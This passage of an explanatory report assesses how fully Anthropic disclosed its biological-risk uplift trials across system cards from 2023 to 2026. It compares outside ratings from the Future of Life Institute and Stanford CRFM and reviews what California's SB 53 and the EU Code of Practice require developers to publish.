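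| Who graded | The firm, but not the graders' qualifications | Not satisfied |
| How they graded | Not whether they knew which group wrote each plan | Not satisfied |
| Agreement between graders | Nothing | Not satisfied |
| Model version and safeguards | Safeguards removed, but no exact version for Opus 4 | Partly satisfied |
| Main results | Averages, with no explanation of why it chose them | Partly satisfied |
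| Uncertainty | "±" without a definition | Not satisfied |
| People in the comparison group | An approximate number and the recruiters' names, but no qualifications | Not satisfied |
| Conditions for that group | Time and resources, but not pay or hours worked | Partly satisfied |
| Overall conclusion | The decision and the evidence for it | Satisfied |

The trial scores 4.5 out of 13, counting half a point for each partly satisfied criterion. This total should not be compared too closely with the benchmark scores, because it covers only some of the standard's criteria, which were designed for a different kind of test.

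Anthropic explained the threat and its decision well. Most of the missing information concerns the participants and how Deloitte marked their work. Of the six criteria the trial fails, only the example of the task raises an obvious safety problem, and Anthropic could probably publish even that with heavy redactions. Meeting the other five would not have taken much space. McCaslin and colleagues wrote model answers for their standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

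They also mention this trial by name. They think such tests can provide valuable information, but less if outsiders cannot examine the method.

An appendix to STREAM gives provisional advice for uplift trials. It asks developers to report how much experience participants had with AI, what training they received, and how the organisers kept the control group from using AI. Anthropic covered only the training, by mentioning the lack of guidance on using the tools. STREAM recommended borrowing from medicine until the field had its own rules. More guidance has appeared since, including *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which cites STREAM alongside medicine's reporting standards.

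### How outside indices rated Anthropic

In its July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute took its description of the Opus 4 trial from Anthropic's system card. The table therefore shows that only Anthropic had disclosed such a trial, but it is not evidence that the trial was well run.

Two later editions of the Institute's index graded Anthropic as follows.

| Edition | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
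|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | B | A− |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic the highest overall score of eight developers, but criticised it for having no human uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment. Anthropic had published the results of the Claude Opus 4.5 trial in November, so this criticism was out of date when the index came out in December, perhaps because the Institute had finished collecting evidence earlier. Euronews (2025) overstated the criticism, wrongly reporting that Anthropic was "discontinuing" such trials.

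The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still ranked Anthropic first overall among nine developers and gave it the best grade for information sharing. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, and Google DeepMind also received a C+. OpenAI's grade fell from B to C+ too, so the graders may have become stricter. Both categories cover much more than biology, and a lower grade does not show that Anthropic became more secretive about its trials.

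The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gave Anthropic only 3 of the 18 points for disclosing what data it trains its models on and how it processes that data. Anthropic explained many of these omissions by saying that the information was proprietary. These omissions don't directly concern the biological tests, but they show that companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Some of the unexplained gaps in the uplift trial could have a similar cause, such as the terms of Anthropic's contracts.

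### From 2023 to the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's disclosure has improved greatly since the 2023 red-teaming.

| Date | Model | New details | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Claude | The length of the red-teaming | Any scores |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average scores with and without the model, and thresholds | How it chose 2.8× and 5× |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Approximate group sizes | Participants' qualifications |
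| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Participants' level of education and average critical failures | The control group's average score |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Exact group sizes, and the experts' grading scale and marks | The easier mark it had used in November |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | A list of the faults that kept the model below CB-2 | Any numerical mark for that decision |

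Anthropic now says more about who took part and what they did. But the latest card in the table has no numerical marks like those of 2025, so readers cannot measure how close the model came to the threshold.

Anthropic also does less human testing on its smaller models. Anthropic (2026) says in its Transparency Hub model summaries that it used only automated tests to assess the chemical and biological abilities of Claude Haiku 5.5, because the model was not among its most capable. It treated Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and gave it matching safeguards, but decided that the model had not reached CB-2 because more capable models had not.

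That reserves expensive trials for the models that need them most, and Haiku 5.5 did score below Claude Opus 5 on the tests related to CB-1. But the CB-2 decision for a small model then depends on the evidence about larger ones, including any gaps in that evidence. If the experts were wrong about Mythos 5.1, for example, the conclusion about Haiku 5.5 would be weaker too. The comparison between the two models is also imperfect, because Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

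The summaries are also much vaguer about weapons than about other subjects. Anthropic gives Haiku 5.5's refusal rate for harmful coding requests as 84.3%, but says only that the model's results on the four CB-1 tests were similar to or higher than one model's and lower than another's. The summary has no figures for checking Anthropic's conclusion about weapons, and Anthropic refers readers to the system cards for the full published results.

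### What the law requires

No law specifically required Anthropic to publish the Opus 4 results in May 2025. Rules in California and the European Union have since changed the legal position for newer models.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

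The law does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, and it sets no rules on sample sizes or margins of error. A sentence saying that Deloitte graded a trial might satisfy the duty on outside involvement. The rules on redaction are stricter. A developer may remove information to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Anthropic's brief statement in 2025 that some thresholds and results were sensitive would provide little of that explanation.

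The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, goes further on outside testing. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic has signed it. Signatories must always assess certain risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. They agree to test the model for these risks themselves and to have qualified, independent external evaluators test it too. They don't need external evaluators if the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and failed to appoint any.

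Under the code, testing by the government institutes is probably a clearer case of external evaluation than Deloitte's grading of a trial whose thresholds Anthropic had set. Signatories must include any available reports from external evaluators in the report they send to the EU's AI Office, subject to confidentiality. They have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. European officials may therefore learn details of a future trial that remain unpublished, such as the exact group sizes and the meaning of "±".
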